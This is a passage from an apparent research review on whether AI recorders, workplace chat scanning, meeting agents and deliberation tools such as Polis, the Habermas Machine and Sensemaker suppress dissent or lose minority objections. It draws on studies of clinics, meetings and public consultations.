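where p is the chance that the work turns out well, which rises with effort, and μ is the chance that the employer notices poor work. The worker earns w in this job and would get w₀ after losing it. Monitoring raises μ. Suppose a careful worker fails 10% of the time and a careless one 40%. If monitoring raises μ from 0.3 to 0.9, the careless worker's risk of dismissal rises from 12% to 36%, which is a strong reason to take care. But the careful worker's risk also triples, from 3% to 9%.

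If the worker could easily get an equally good job, w − w₀ would be zero and the threat would disappear, however closely the employer watched. Monitoring would still do harm, because in the model it also undermines trust and makes effort more unpleasant, even without punishment. Applied to dissent, the model implies that a guarantee against retaliation would remove one reason for silence but not the other. Belloc and colleagues use the model to interpret their results and do not estimate the two effects separately.

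Siegel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the two effects. When the monitoring system gave workers feedback on their performance, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 and with job satisfaction at −0.31. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10, neither clearly different from zero. Performance targets also strengthened the link with dissatisfaction, but not with stress. Data collection may therefore trouble people less than receiving judgements based on it.

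However, this comparison is between different studies, which also differed in other ways. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.16 with stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories, so if more of the feedback studies took place in real workplaces, that could explain part of the gap. Ravid and colleagues also found more stress even where employers gave no reason for the monitoring and had not said they would use it to judge anyone. Feedback also differs from punishment, and no study in either analysis seems to have kept the recording constant while varying whether a manager could penalise people for what they said.

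### AI that scans workplace chat

Some employers now have AI read their staff's messages, as the chief executive of Coinbase has described. Researchers do not yet seem to have measured whether people disagree less in a chat that AI scans, so predictions have to rely on studies of older tools.

Ravid and colleagues class monitoring of thoughts and feelings, including reading personal emails, as the most invasive kind, ahead of tracking location or typing speed. Scanning chats for mood or discontent would probably belong in the same class. The data from Ravid and colleagues do not yet confirm that workers mind such monitoring more. Monitoring aimed at the person had a correlation of 0.22 with stress, compared with 0.17 for monitoring aimed at tasks, and the difference was not significant. But few studies had examined monitoring of thoughts or feelings, so the comparison mostly concerns methods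 such as video and location tracking.

Employers can keep messages without letting managers browse them. Thiel and colleagues give the example of Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and legal compliance require. If fear of punishment keeps people quiet, this limit should make staff more candid, but Thiel and colleagues do not report whether it does.

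Scanning could also discourage doubters from having the side conversations that help dissent start. Staff could move to encrypted apps on their own phones, as the Turkish couriers did. Doubters would still find each other, but the employer would not hear their objections or have a record of them.

Chat is also easier to study because the software saves messages whether or not AI reads them, so researchers would not need to install a recorder. A company could randomly assign teams to one of three conditions and tell each team its condition.

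| Condition | Who sees what the AI finds |
|---|---|
| No AI scanning | Nobody |
| AI scanning | An outside researcher only |
| AI scanning | The team's managers |

A difference between the first two groups would be due to the scanning itself, and a difference between the last two would be due to managers' access. Afterwards, with the teams' permission, researchers could count objections in the same way in all three groups. They would also have to ask people what they had said outside the company's chat, because a team that had moved its arguments to private phones would otherwise look the same as one that had stopped arguing.

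## Studies of AI recorders in meetings, clinics and daily life

Researchers have begun to study AI recorders directly, mostly in clinics and in trials of meeting software. The samples are small, and most of the evidence is people's accounts of their own or others' behaviour. But people already use these recorders or may soon use them, so applying the results to an office takes less guesswork than applying those of an experiment in which researchers threatened to send tapes to the FBI.

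### Patients who want the scribe off

Medical consultations are a good place to look for a chilling effect because patients often have something embarrassing to tell their doctor. A patient who doesn't mention having stopped a treatment may be hiding a disagreement with the doctor, though leaving out a symptom is not dissent.

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used AI scribes. In autumn 2024 they shadowed five of the doctors, had the other 12 walk through how they used the software, and interviewed all 17. Seven described patients whose openness depended on the scribe. One patient agreed to it but later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another would not let it record a sensitive problem, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought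 this patient did not want anyone else forming an opinion of him or writing a note about him.

If the doctor was right, exposure explains the patient's reaction better than fear of punishment does, because deleting the recording should have removed most of the risk. But the patient may not have believed the promise to delete it, and the researchers interviewed no patients who could have explained the reaction.

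The seven doctors out of 17 each remembered at least one patient holding back, which does not mean that 41% of patients do. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week would count among the seven after remembering a single case in several months. However, a doctor has no way to notice when a patient quietly leaves something out. Some doctors also chose not to mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments, so the patients most likely to hold back may never have encountered it.

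The same doctors reported benefits that could make patients more open. Ten said the scribe helped them listen, because they no longer had to type. One said patients with mental health problems felt more heard. Eleven said conversations could move more freely between topics, since the software would sort them out afterwards. Without a scribe, doctors still take notes, usually while looking at a screen. With one, some patients may hold some things back but still say more overall because the doctor is more attentive. The doctors were volunteers, and 14 of the 17 were satisfied with their scribe, so they may have been quicker to notice its benefits.

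Surveys of patients are mostly favourable too. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 77 of 103 patients were comfortable with their doctor using an AI scribe, but 61 did not want the software's vendor to have their data, so at least 35 held both views. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* surveyed patients before their hospital introduced a scribe. Of 1,330 comments about concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes and 13% expressed dislike of being recorded. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed patients who had experienced a scribe and found that most considered it helpful, but it did not ask about privacy or trust, and most respondents were 70 or older. These surveys measured attitudes, so they do not show whether patients who are comfortable with scribes in general still withhold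 information, such as a drinking problem, when one is recording.

### What doctors say aloud

Scribes also changed what the Toronto doctors said. A scribe can only record what is said aloud, so doctors described their findings during examinations and summarised the plan at the end. Ten of them thought this helped patients understand their care. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one doctor expected to present assessments more systematically when using a scribe. Both findings resemble the discipline effect among newer members of the Fed's committee.

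Doctors did not say everything aloud, however. One told a patient that her lump needed investigating, and only afterwards typed that the mass was large, fixed and concerning. Another waited for a patient to leave before adding a line about severe health anxiety. They held back because the patient was in the room, not because of who might read the record later. A doctor who types notes can record a suspicion silently during the visit. An AI scribe, like a meeting notetaker, records only what is said aloud, so the doctor must either voice the suspicion in front of the patient or remember to add it later.

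Scribes can also give a stray remark too much weight. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. Huang and colleagues did not examine whether patients became more careful after such errors, but an employee whose passing comment became the first line of a meeting summary might well make fewer such comments afterward.

### Seven months of logged conversation

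Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, logged his side of his face-to-face conversations for seven months, whereas patients meet a scribe for a few minutes at a time. He has a speech impairment and talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen, a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes the log, which ran from November 2024 to May 2025 and contained 19,764 messages. His team used it to train an AI model to suggest phrases in his own style.

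Within two weeks Weinberg noticed that he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. He described the change as automatic. Once, when he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app to keep the complaint out of the log.

He seems to have worried less about who might read the log than about what the model would learn from it. He sometimes held back a joke with close friends because he did not want the AI to pick it up and repeat it elsewhere. This worry had some basis, because the trained model occasionally suggested private details in settings where they did not belong. Theories of surveillance written before such models existed do not include this motive. Employees might have the same worry about an assistant that learns from their meetings, even if they trust every person who can open the transcripts.

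One person's diary cannot show how common this reaction is. Weinberg was also designing the system and studying its effects, so he paid unusual attention to his own speech. He had no log from the months before, so nobody can count the jokes he stopped making. But only the speaker can report a remark he decided not to make. His change of app is the strongest evidence because it is an action rather than a feeling. It also shows that he still made the complaint to his friend, but where the log would not record it.

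Weinberg's app recorded only his side of each conversation, but wearable AI recorders can capture everyone nearby, including people who never chose to use one. People also keep a wearable on between conversations, so others may have to guess when it is running. A colleague who wanted to complain to the wearer could not switch apps as Weinberg did, and would have to ask them to turn the device off or say nothing.

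### How caution gets into training data

Before training the model, Weinberg's team filtered out another 269 messages for offensive language, about 1.4% of the total, partly because Weinberg did not trust an AI to judge when swearing was appropriate. The resulting model was more polite than he was because its training data lacked the jokes he had held back and the swearing the filter removed.

De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is in the Room?*, fear that this could happen unintentionally in children's emergency care. Some hospitals now record resuscitations so that AI systems can document procedures, assess teams and learn from the footage. Their article is a position paper based on other people's research, with no interviews of its own. They cite a study of staff views on a programme for reviewing videos of trauma care, which they say found that recording influenced decisions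 and restrained people's emotions. They also cite research in which staff saw the benefits of reviewing videos but worried that others would later judge decisions they had made under extreme time pressure.

Suppose experienced doctors depart from standard procedure, with good reason, in 20 of every 100 emergencies, but in only 10 when a camera is running, because the standard choice is easier to defend afterwards. An AI system trained on the recordings would underestimate by half how often good doctors depart from procedure, and it might flag a justified departure as a mistake. De Masi and colleagues warn that such models would encode "performance rather than practice". If doctors then followed the AI's advice, later recordings would contain even fewer departures.

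Observation can also improve what people do. De Masi and colleagues cite a study in which hospital staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. Recordings of people behaving better than usual might be good training material, as long as nobody mistakes them for ordinary care. But the study compared direct observation with automated monitoring, so it is better evidence about the effect of a human observer than about the effect of a machine recording.

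An AI meeting assistant could learn a similar bias. If employees soften their objections whenever a notetaker is running, the transcripts will contain few blunt ones, and a model trained on them may treat a blunt objection as out of place. The easiest part of this prediction to test is whether employees soften their objections when recorded. De Masi and colleagues propose comparing how medical teams communicate with and without recording, and the same comparison would work in an office.

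### AI agents that try to improve meetings

Some researchers have built AI agents that observe meetings and try to improve them. The agent in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* privately asks quieter members whether they feel able to speak up and contradict others, and alerts the host if they do not. Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025), in *Are We On Track?*, tested an agent that asks the group whether it has strayed from its goal. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tested one that collects feedback after a meeting and delivers it before the next.

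| What the agent did | Who took part | What they felt or reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed quiet members' discomfort | 68 people in 12 groups, 7 of them with the agent | Groups with the agent rated some aspects of their meetings better | Hosts and talkative members mostly disregarded its advice |
| Asked whether the meeting was on track | 15 employees watching replays of their own meetings | 6 of the 11 who were not managers feared being judged or called out | Not measured |
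| Passed on feedback, in a laboratory | 28 people in 7 groups | They said it strongly influenced how they took part | Speaking time became more equal, but possibly by chance |
| Passed on feedback, in a consulting firm | 10 employees | Some said they became more mindful | 4 gave feedback, and 1 of them made a substantive criticism |

The agent that relayed discomfort joined groups of students ranking items for survival on a lifeboat. It tracked only how long each person spoke, but the researchers had it tell the students vaguely that it was observing "conversational dynamics", to see whether this would make them uneasy. None of the 18 people interviewed reported bad feelings about its presence. One said it would be easier to be honest with the agent because it was not alive.

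This is evidence against the idea that any visible AI observer makes people uncomfortable. However, the students had no boss, and the lifeboat task had no real consequences for them. One student warned that a boss who disliked someone could use the information against that person. The researchers also recorded all 12 groups, including those without the agent, so the study has no data on how people behave when nobody is recording.

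Few students used the agent to criticise anyone. The agent asked 17 of the quieter members three questions, and seven answered all of them. The third question offered to pass an anonymous comment to the host, but only one person sent a comment. The agent's advice to the three most talkative people also had little effect. Two of them missed every message. The third read the messages but felt they already treated everyone fairly, while a quieter member of the same group was frustrated by how little time there was for discussion.

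Groups with the agent still reported fewer problems with communication and status. The researchers suspect a placebo effect, in which people rate a meeting better because an AI system is supposed to be helping. A company that judged a similar tool only by surveying its staff might wrongly conclude that quiet employees were speaking up more.

Chen and colleagues studied 15 employees of a global technology company, who each donated a recording of a real meeting. As the participants rewatched their recordings, an AI agent interrupted with questions, and they imagined how they would have reacted during the meeting. Some feared that colleagues would see them as unprofessional or as wasting time if the AI flagged what they were saying. Three of the four managers worried that junior staff would lose their voice if managers alone decided when the group should stop and reflect.

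Such an agent could easily mistake an objection for a digression. If the stated goal of the Thursday meeting was to plan the release, the engineer's doubts about releasing at all would be off track. But participants also thought the agent could help dissenters. One thought it would let a group reconsider a point without anyone feeling attacked. Another had noticed their own meeting drifting but said nothing because someone else was leading it. An AI system that pointed out the drift would have spared that person the risk of speaking up.

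These reactions were hypothetical, like the answers to Penney's scenarios. Everyone in each donated meeting had agreed to share the recording with researchers, so teams that dislike being recorded are probably missing from the sample.

The agent that passed on feedback put more pressure on people to change. Before the second meeting, it asked each person to set a goal, such as letting others speak, and then to recall a time when they had failed to meet it. In the laboratory, this made people feel that the agent had influenced them. Speaking time also became more equal, but a difference at least that large would occur about 11% of the time even if the agent had no effect. Every group had the goal-setting conversation before its second meeting rather than its first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

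In the laboratory, where the groups were friends or colleagues, 20 of 28 people gave feedback. At the consulting firm only four of ten did, and three of those offered only praise. Employees said they were too busy to give feedback and that the agent's questions did not suit a quick daily check-in. The size of the meetings probably mattered too, because most had only two people, often a supervisor and someone junior, and the supervisor would have known who had made an anonymous complaint.

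Junior staff liked the idea of criticising their superiors without a confrontation. Senior staff were more doubtful, and one argued that consultants need to learn to give difficult feedback in person. Both views are reasonable, but an employee who stays silent because they are too nervous to criticise a supervisor directly gets no practice in giving such feedback.

### Whether people get used to a recorder

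The best evidence that people stop caring about recorders comes from research with video cameras. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies, published from 1984 to 2022, with 2,586 participants. In 23 of them, the researchers reported that the camera did not change behaviour. Researchers in nine studies asked participants directly, and on average 15% said they had behaved differently (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%). Six studies found that people grew more comfortable the longer they were filmed.

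The studies varied widely around this average, and none scored more than six out of nine for quality. Most relied on participants to notice and admit that they had changed. The cameras belonged to researchers, who rarely have any say over a participant's pay or promotion.

Even if 15% is right, the effect on a group could be larger than that figure suggests. If each of seven people had a separate 15% chance of reacting to a recorder, the chance that at least one would react is 68%. Usually this would hardly matter, since the person might only sit up straighter. But if that person would have been the first to object, the group could lose several objections under Granovetter's threshold model.

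Familiarity may also remove only some worries. People can forget a camera in the corner because it stops attracting their attention. In four survey replies reported in *AutoMeet*, people objected that recordings preserve statements nobody meant to be final, and recordings still do this however long the recorder has been there. Weinberg's caution grew during his first two weeks of logging, though one person's experience is weak evidence against six studies.

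### Records that help people take part

Some people may contribute more because an AI system is recording. *AnchorNote* (2026) tested an augmented-reality system that turns speech into notes for groups working in the same room. One participant no longer had to write while thinking and "could just think out loud". Another concentrated on the system instead of the task, and a third doubted that the AI could capture nuances. The system freed people from the distraction of taking notes, but they were then distracted by having to check that it had heard them correctly.

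The benefit could be greatest for people who find it hard to speak quickly. According to Weinberg and colleagues, AAC users type about 12 to 18 words a minute, while people speak at 125 to 185. A 30-word objection takes about 12 seconds to say at 150 words a minute and two minutes to type at 15, by which time the group may have moved on. A model can learn a user's style and suggest the rest of a sentence, but it needs a log of what that person has said before. The log that made Weinberg more guarded could also help someone like him object in time.

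Houtti and colleagues describe MeetingScript, a system that displays a live transcript like a chat so that people can add ideas in writing while others talk. This might help quiet people and those working in a second language, who could reread a sentence they had missed. However, Harrison and Macchiarella (2026), in *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, argue that people speaking a second language are more anxious when recorded, because their mistakes become permanent. They write from experience in professional associations and name no studies. Both effects are plausible. Showing the transcript live and deleting it afterwards might keep most of the benefit without preserving people's mistakes.

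Some companies that sell AI assistants say that recording makes meetings more equal. *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company's biggest liability* (Angelo, 2026) mentions research by an unnamed AI startup that found contributors spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings. A company that sells an AI assistant benefits from this result. A notetaker also collects data only from the meetings it attends, so its data alone cannot show whether contributors speak less in unrecorded ones. Teams whose members already speak about equally may be more willing to use a notetaker.

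Equal speaking time would not show whether recording affects dissent. If managers become more guarded when recorded and talk less, everyone else's share of the time rises even if they speak no more than before. An employee can also give a ten-minute progress report and leave out anything that would annoy the manager.

### When notetakers go wrong

People could also learn to be careful from news reports of mishaps. Angelo quotes Arielle Patrick of the advisory firm Upland Workshop, who says that clients have lost legal privilege, which keeps communication with lawyers confidential, because a notetaker sent notes from a private meeting to a group that included no lawyer. Patrick gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happens. The risk helps explain why lawyers such as Justin Daniels are wary of notetakers.

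Angelo also describes notetakers that stay on a call after the employee who brought them has left, while the remaining colleagues may not realise they are still being recorded. Their candour would suffer once they found out. In the last few minutes of a call, after the manager has gone, a colleague who kept quiet on Thursday might tell the engineer, "I thought you were right." If that remark turned up in the manager's copy of the notes, the colleague would probably not risk another on a call, even with the notetaker switched off.

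## Tests of AI tools that collect and summarise public opinion

AI notetakers record people who came to a meeting for some other reason. Governments and charities also use AI tools specifically to collect opinions, often from thousands of people who will never meet. These people expect their comments to be kept, and they are usually addressing officials or neighbours rather than a boss. They may still hold back, but there is also a greater risk that the software or its operators will lose an objection before it reaches decision-makers.

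### How Polis maps disagreement

Polis is an open-source platform that became well known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. An organiser starts a conversation with short statements, such as "The high street should close to cars on Saturdays". Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to anyone.

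Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and the cell stays blank if the participant never voted on the statement. Polis then uses principal component analysis, which compresses the many columns into two, to place participants on a map where people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering divides them into two to five groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre. Polis repeats these calculations as votes arrive.

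Polis then identifies the statements that divide the groups and those that every group tends to accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls support across groups "group informed consensus". Suppose one group has 80 participants and another has 20. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one accept a statement, it has 76% support overall. A second statement has 70% support in each group. A simple count ranks the first statement higher, but group informed consensus ranks the second higher because support in the large group cannot make up for rejection in the small one.

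In *Polis*, a description of its platform, the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project says that organisers usually pass both the consensus statements and the divisive ones to decision-makers or a further discussion.

### Where Polis can lose a minority

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 6.5 million votes from 119 Polis conversations and found several points at which choices by the platform's developers or conveners shaped the result. One is the order of the statements. Polis chooses the next statement at random, but with weights given by

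priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where S is the number of votes so far, a is roughly the share of them that agree, p is roughly the share that pass, and E is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last term gives new statements a temporary boost. More exactly, a is the number of agreements plus one, divided by S plus two. A statement with 6 agreements in 50 votes therefore has an a of 7/52, and one with 40 agreements has an a of 41/52. If the two are otherwise alike, the popular statement is about 34 times as likely to come up next. A minority's objection can partly make up for this if it separates the groups clearly, since that raises E. Polis did not always work this way. It gave all statements equal weight before 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

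The number of groups also depends partly on the software. Polis reported only two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with a recorded result. Gelauff re-ran the clustering on the final votes from scratch, rather than from the previous result as Polis does, and got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a larger one. Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are more correct. But the software could merge a small third camp into a larger group, and group-informed consensus would then no longer protect it.

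Conveners have the most direct control, because they can reject statements. They rejected about 45% of the 37,366 statements submitted in the conversations Gelauff could classify, and Polis did not tell the participants who wrote them. A few large conversations account for much of this. The typical share rejected was 14% where participants had few statements to vote on and 30% where they had many. Rejected statements that had already drawn at least ten votes had more passes than other statements but not significantly more disagreement, so conveners were probably removing unclear or irrelevant statements more than controversial ones. The same check is impossible for statements that conveners blocked before anyone voted.

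Participants were willing to reject what conveners had written, disagreeing in 29.4% of votes on the opening statements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' own statements. Gelauff considers whether this gap may arise because people who have just seen many agreeable statements feel pressure to write another. The weighting could also explain some of the gap, since it shows popular statements more often. People took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority, but the delay could reflect doubt as easily as fear.

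### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, produces a single text instead of a map. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

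Each member writes a private paragraph giving an opinion and usually a reason. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the drafts that do well. Members rank those drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

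The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, and was trained and promised a bonus for popular statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. But the mediators were not professionals, and outside raters saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

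The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minorities. They used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, and then estimated w in

statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion

Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. In the first statements, the weight given to minority views (w) was 0.29, matching their share, and after the critiques it rose to 0.36. On a scale where the majority's position is 1 and the minority's is −1, the statement moved from 0.42 to 0.28. Minority members evidently objected to the first version, and the system then gave their views more weight.

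This measure captures a statement's position but not the reasons for it. A draft that says "there are good arguments on both sides" would fall near the middle of the line without containing any of those arguments. A draft could therefore give the right weight to the view of someone who opposes votes at 16 because of how schools teach politics, but leave out that reason.

### Whether groups moved together

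Members' own views also converged. The researchers scored agreement in each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, changing a three-to-two split to four-to-one raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person switching sides in this way in every five discussions. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

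Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. Some people who changed their position had probably heard a better argument, and others may have taken the group statement as a sign that they were outnumbered. Members gave their ratings privately, which should have reduced the pressure to conform. They gave them straight after the session, so the experiment does not show whether the changes lasted.

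Separate groups often changed their views in the same direction. For a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the British population and had every group discuss the same nine questions. They found some evidence that the groups' views shifted together on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that groups moved because the machine's statements leaned one way, but this analysis was exploratory. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence within groups when groups preferred their statements, so the procedure may be more responsible than the AI.

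The 2024 system used Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, and later work has concentrated on the design. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that a convener could change the rule for counting the predicted ballots to give minorities more weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a good average is not enough and looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the discussion to AI representatives, because reading drafts and writing critiques takes more time than many people have. In the 2024 system, minorities gained weight at the critique stage, so a dissenter using a system like Habermolt would depend on their AI representative to predict their objections accurately.

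### From thousands of remarks to a few themes

Sensemaker, a set of tools from Google's Jigsaw unit, summarises statements that people have already submitted, for example through Polis. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a language model first identifies topics and subtopics and sorts the statements into them. It then describes up to five themes for each subtopic, using the text of the statements but not the votes. For the separate sections on common ground and differences of opinion, software selects statements by their votes, excluding any with fewer than 20, and the model summarises the selected statements with links to the originals.

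The 20-vote minimum stops two enthusiastic votes from looking like broad support. But an unpopular statement that Polis has rarely shown may never reach 20 votes. The report also highlights the five subtopics with the most statements, where a rare objection is unlikely to appear. The overview condenses the themes from every subtopic but does not draw on the sections about common ground and disagreement, and it may be all that a busy official reads.

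The tools had a large public trial in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in February and March 2025. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that nearly 8,000 residents suggested ideas for the area's next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on them. Local leaders told Jigsaw that the resulting report saved them an average of 28 days of reading, and 90% said they understood the community's wishes better. These answers show that the leaders found the report useful, but checking whether it was complete would require comparing it with the residents' statements.

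Cortico's partner organisations record conversations among four to six people, and software transcribes them. Participants and facilitators mark passages that matter to them, and AI tools help people find themes across many conversations. The partners can then publish short audio clips or medleys of voices. A clip keeps the speaker's words and tone, which a written theme loses, but it also makes the speaker much easier to recognise.

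### What the tools keep and who sees it

| Tool | What it stores or uses | Whether others can identify the speaker | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Each vote with its time, each statement with its author's number, each person's group | Not by name, unless the convener links votes to existing records | Participants and the convener, and the public if the convener publishes a report |
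| Habermas Machine, in the 2024 experiments | Opinions, critiques and rankings | Members wrote privately, though in a group of five others might guess | The group saw the joint statement, and the researchers published their data |
| Sensemaker | Statements, and usually vote counts | Only if the wording gives the author away | Whoever receives the report, which in Bowling Green was everyone |
| Cortico | Audio and transcripts | Often, by voice or by the story | The partner's authorised users, and the public if the partner chooses |

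Polis offers less anonymity than the table suggests. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* says that people can vote without logging in but need a Facebook or Twitter account to comment, unless the convener removes that requirement. The project's *Export* describes data files that replace each person's name with a number, which appears beside both their statements and their votes. A reader who recognises one statement as a neighbour's could therefore look up how that neighbour voted on other statements.

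Cortico's partners control access to their recordings. Cortico's *How does conversation record access work* says that authorised staff can search the conversations and that partners decide whether to make them public. Cortico's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people ask for their data to be deleted, but each partner's own agreement takes priority. Cortico also advises participants "to share only what they are comfortable having heard or reported on the internet". This asks people to censor themselves to some extent, since a tenant might be willing to tell five neighbours about a complaint against a landlord but not want it published online.

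### Twelve objections in a hundred comments

Suppose a town receives 100 comments on a plan to close its high street to cars. Twelve object that disabled customers could no longer reach the pharmacy. The other 88 are about safety (25), air quality (20), cafés (16), buses (14) and street markets (13). A summary of the five most common themes would leave out the pharmacy objection, which has only one comment fewer than street markets.

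A longer summary might add, "Some residents raised concerns about access." That is accurate, but a councillor cannot tell from it how many were concerned, whether they oppose the plan or want a parking bay, or that the problem is getting to a pharmacy. A more useful sentence, about twice as long, would be "Twelve of the 100 comments oppose the closure because disabled customers could not reach the pharmacy."

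An average quality score can hide how poorly a summary represents a minority. For example, 100 commenters might rate from 0 to 1 how well a summary represents their views. If the 88 in the majority give it 0.70 and the 12 in the minority give it 0.20, the average is 0.64. A summary that everyone rates at 0.64 has the same average, even though it represents the minority much better. Researchers therefore have to score separately how well a summary represents minority opinions.

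The number of people who mention a problem can also differ greatly from the number who think it matters. If one of the twelve had posted the pharmacy problem as a statement on Polis, many of the other 88 might have agreed with it even though they hadn't thought of it themselves. A summary based on counts of mentions cannot show this agreement.

### Tests of whether summaries keep minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* scored minority opinions separately and found that every model it tested represented them less well. The researchers tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A smaller model that the researchers had trained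 on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

| How the researchers defined a minority opinion | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The author believed it differed from most people's | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found its content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The researchers compressed a wider scale into scores from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 equals less than 0.2 points. When the researchers chose opinions at random instead, the gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.002, so the bias is real but mostly modest.

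The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in the minority wrote hesitant comments, saying for example that they were not sure what tariffs would do. Summaries may have represented these comments poorly because the comments were vague. One opinion that software flagged as unusual was about tariffs prompting conversations about race, which a policy summary could reasonably omit. Neither definition quite matches the pharmacy case, in which a sizeable minority makes the same clear objection.

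The scoring model is another weak point. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with those of human raters, though this was much better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so. Newer models may also do better, although stronger models had the problem too.

Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample compared a summary from Polis with others, including one produced by an algorithm based on voting theory. Participants felt better represented by the voting-theory summary, so the method of selecting statements matters, as well as the language model that writes them up.

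### Whether people stay away when AI is involved

Objections can also go missing when the people who would have raised them never join the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in organising a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three as done by AI and three as done by humans, then asked how interested people would be in taking part.

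Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small effect given the standard deviation of 1.98. People also expected the discussion to be worse. They were especially wary of AI that summarises content or combines opinions, as these tools do, but hardly minded its use for fact-checking.

The drop was largest among people who see AI as risky. The study's estimates were about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. If worried people made up 40% of a town and were a fifth less likely to join than everyone else, they would be about 35% of participants. This would hardly affect a consultation on parking, but one on the council's own use of AI would underestimate the opposition.

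Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about a hypothetical event, so they did not observe whether anyone stayed away or what those people would have said. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and still preferred them to human-written ones, so experience may reduce reluctance to take part. But these participants had already agreed to join, and the most reluctant people may have declined.

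AI can also help more people take part. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that automatic translation helped Bowling Green reach immigrants. The county had struggled to get useful participation from traditional town halls, so more people may have taken part overall even if AI put some residents off.

### Common ground and hidden conflict

The designers of these tools argue that they can show disagreement on a scale no meeting could. Polis best supports this claim. In a meeting, doubters have to speak in front of everyone, and people who silently agree with them go unrecorded. On Polis, those people can click "agree" beside an objection without anyone watching. Readers can also see which groups reject a proposal and how large they are, which is hard to judge from the noise in a public hall.

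Critics argue that a system built to find agreement will play down conflict, which agonists such as Mouffe regard as a permanent part of politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of discussion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours these tools but warns against "false consensus" and recommends judging them by the quality of discussion rather than by user satisfaction.

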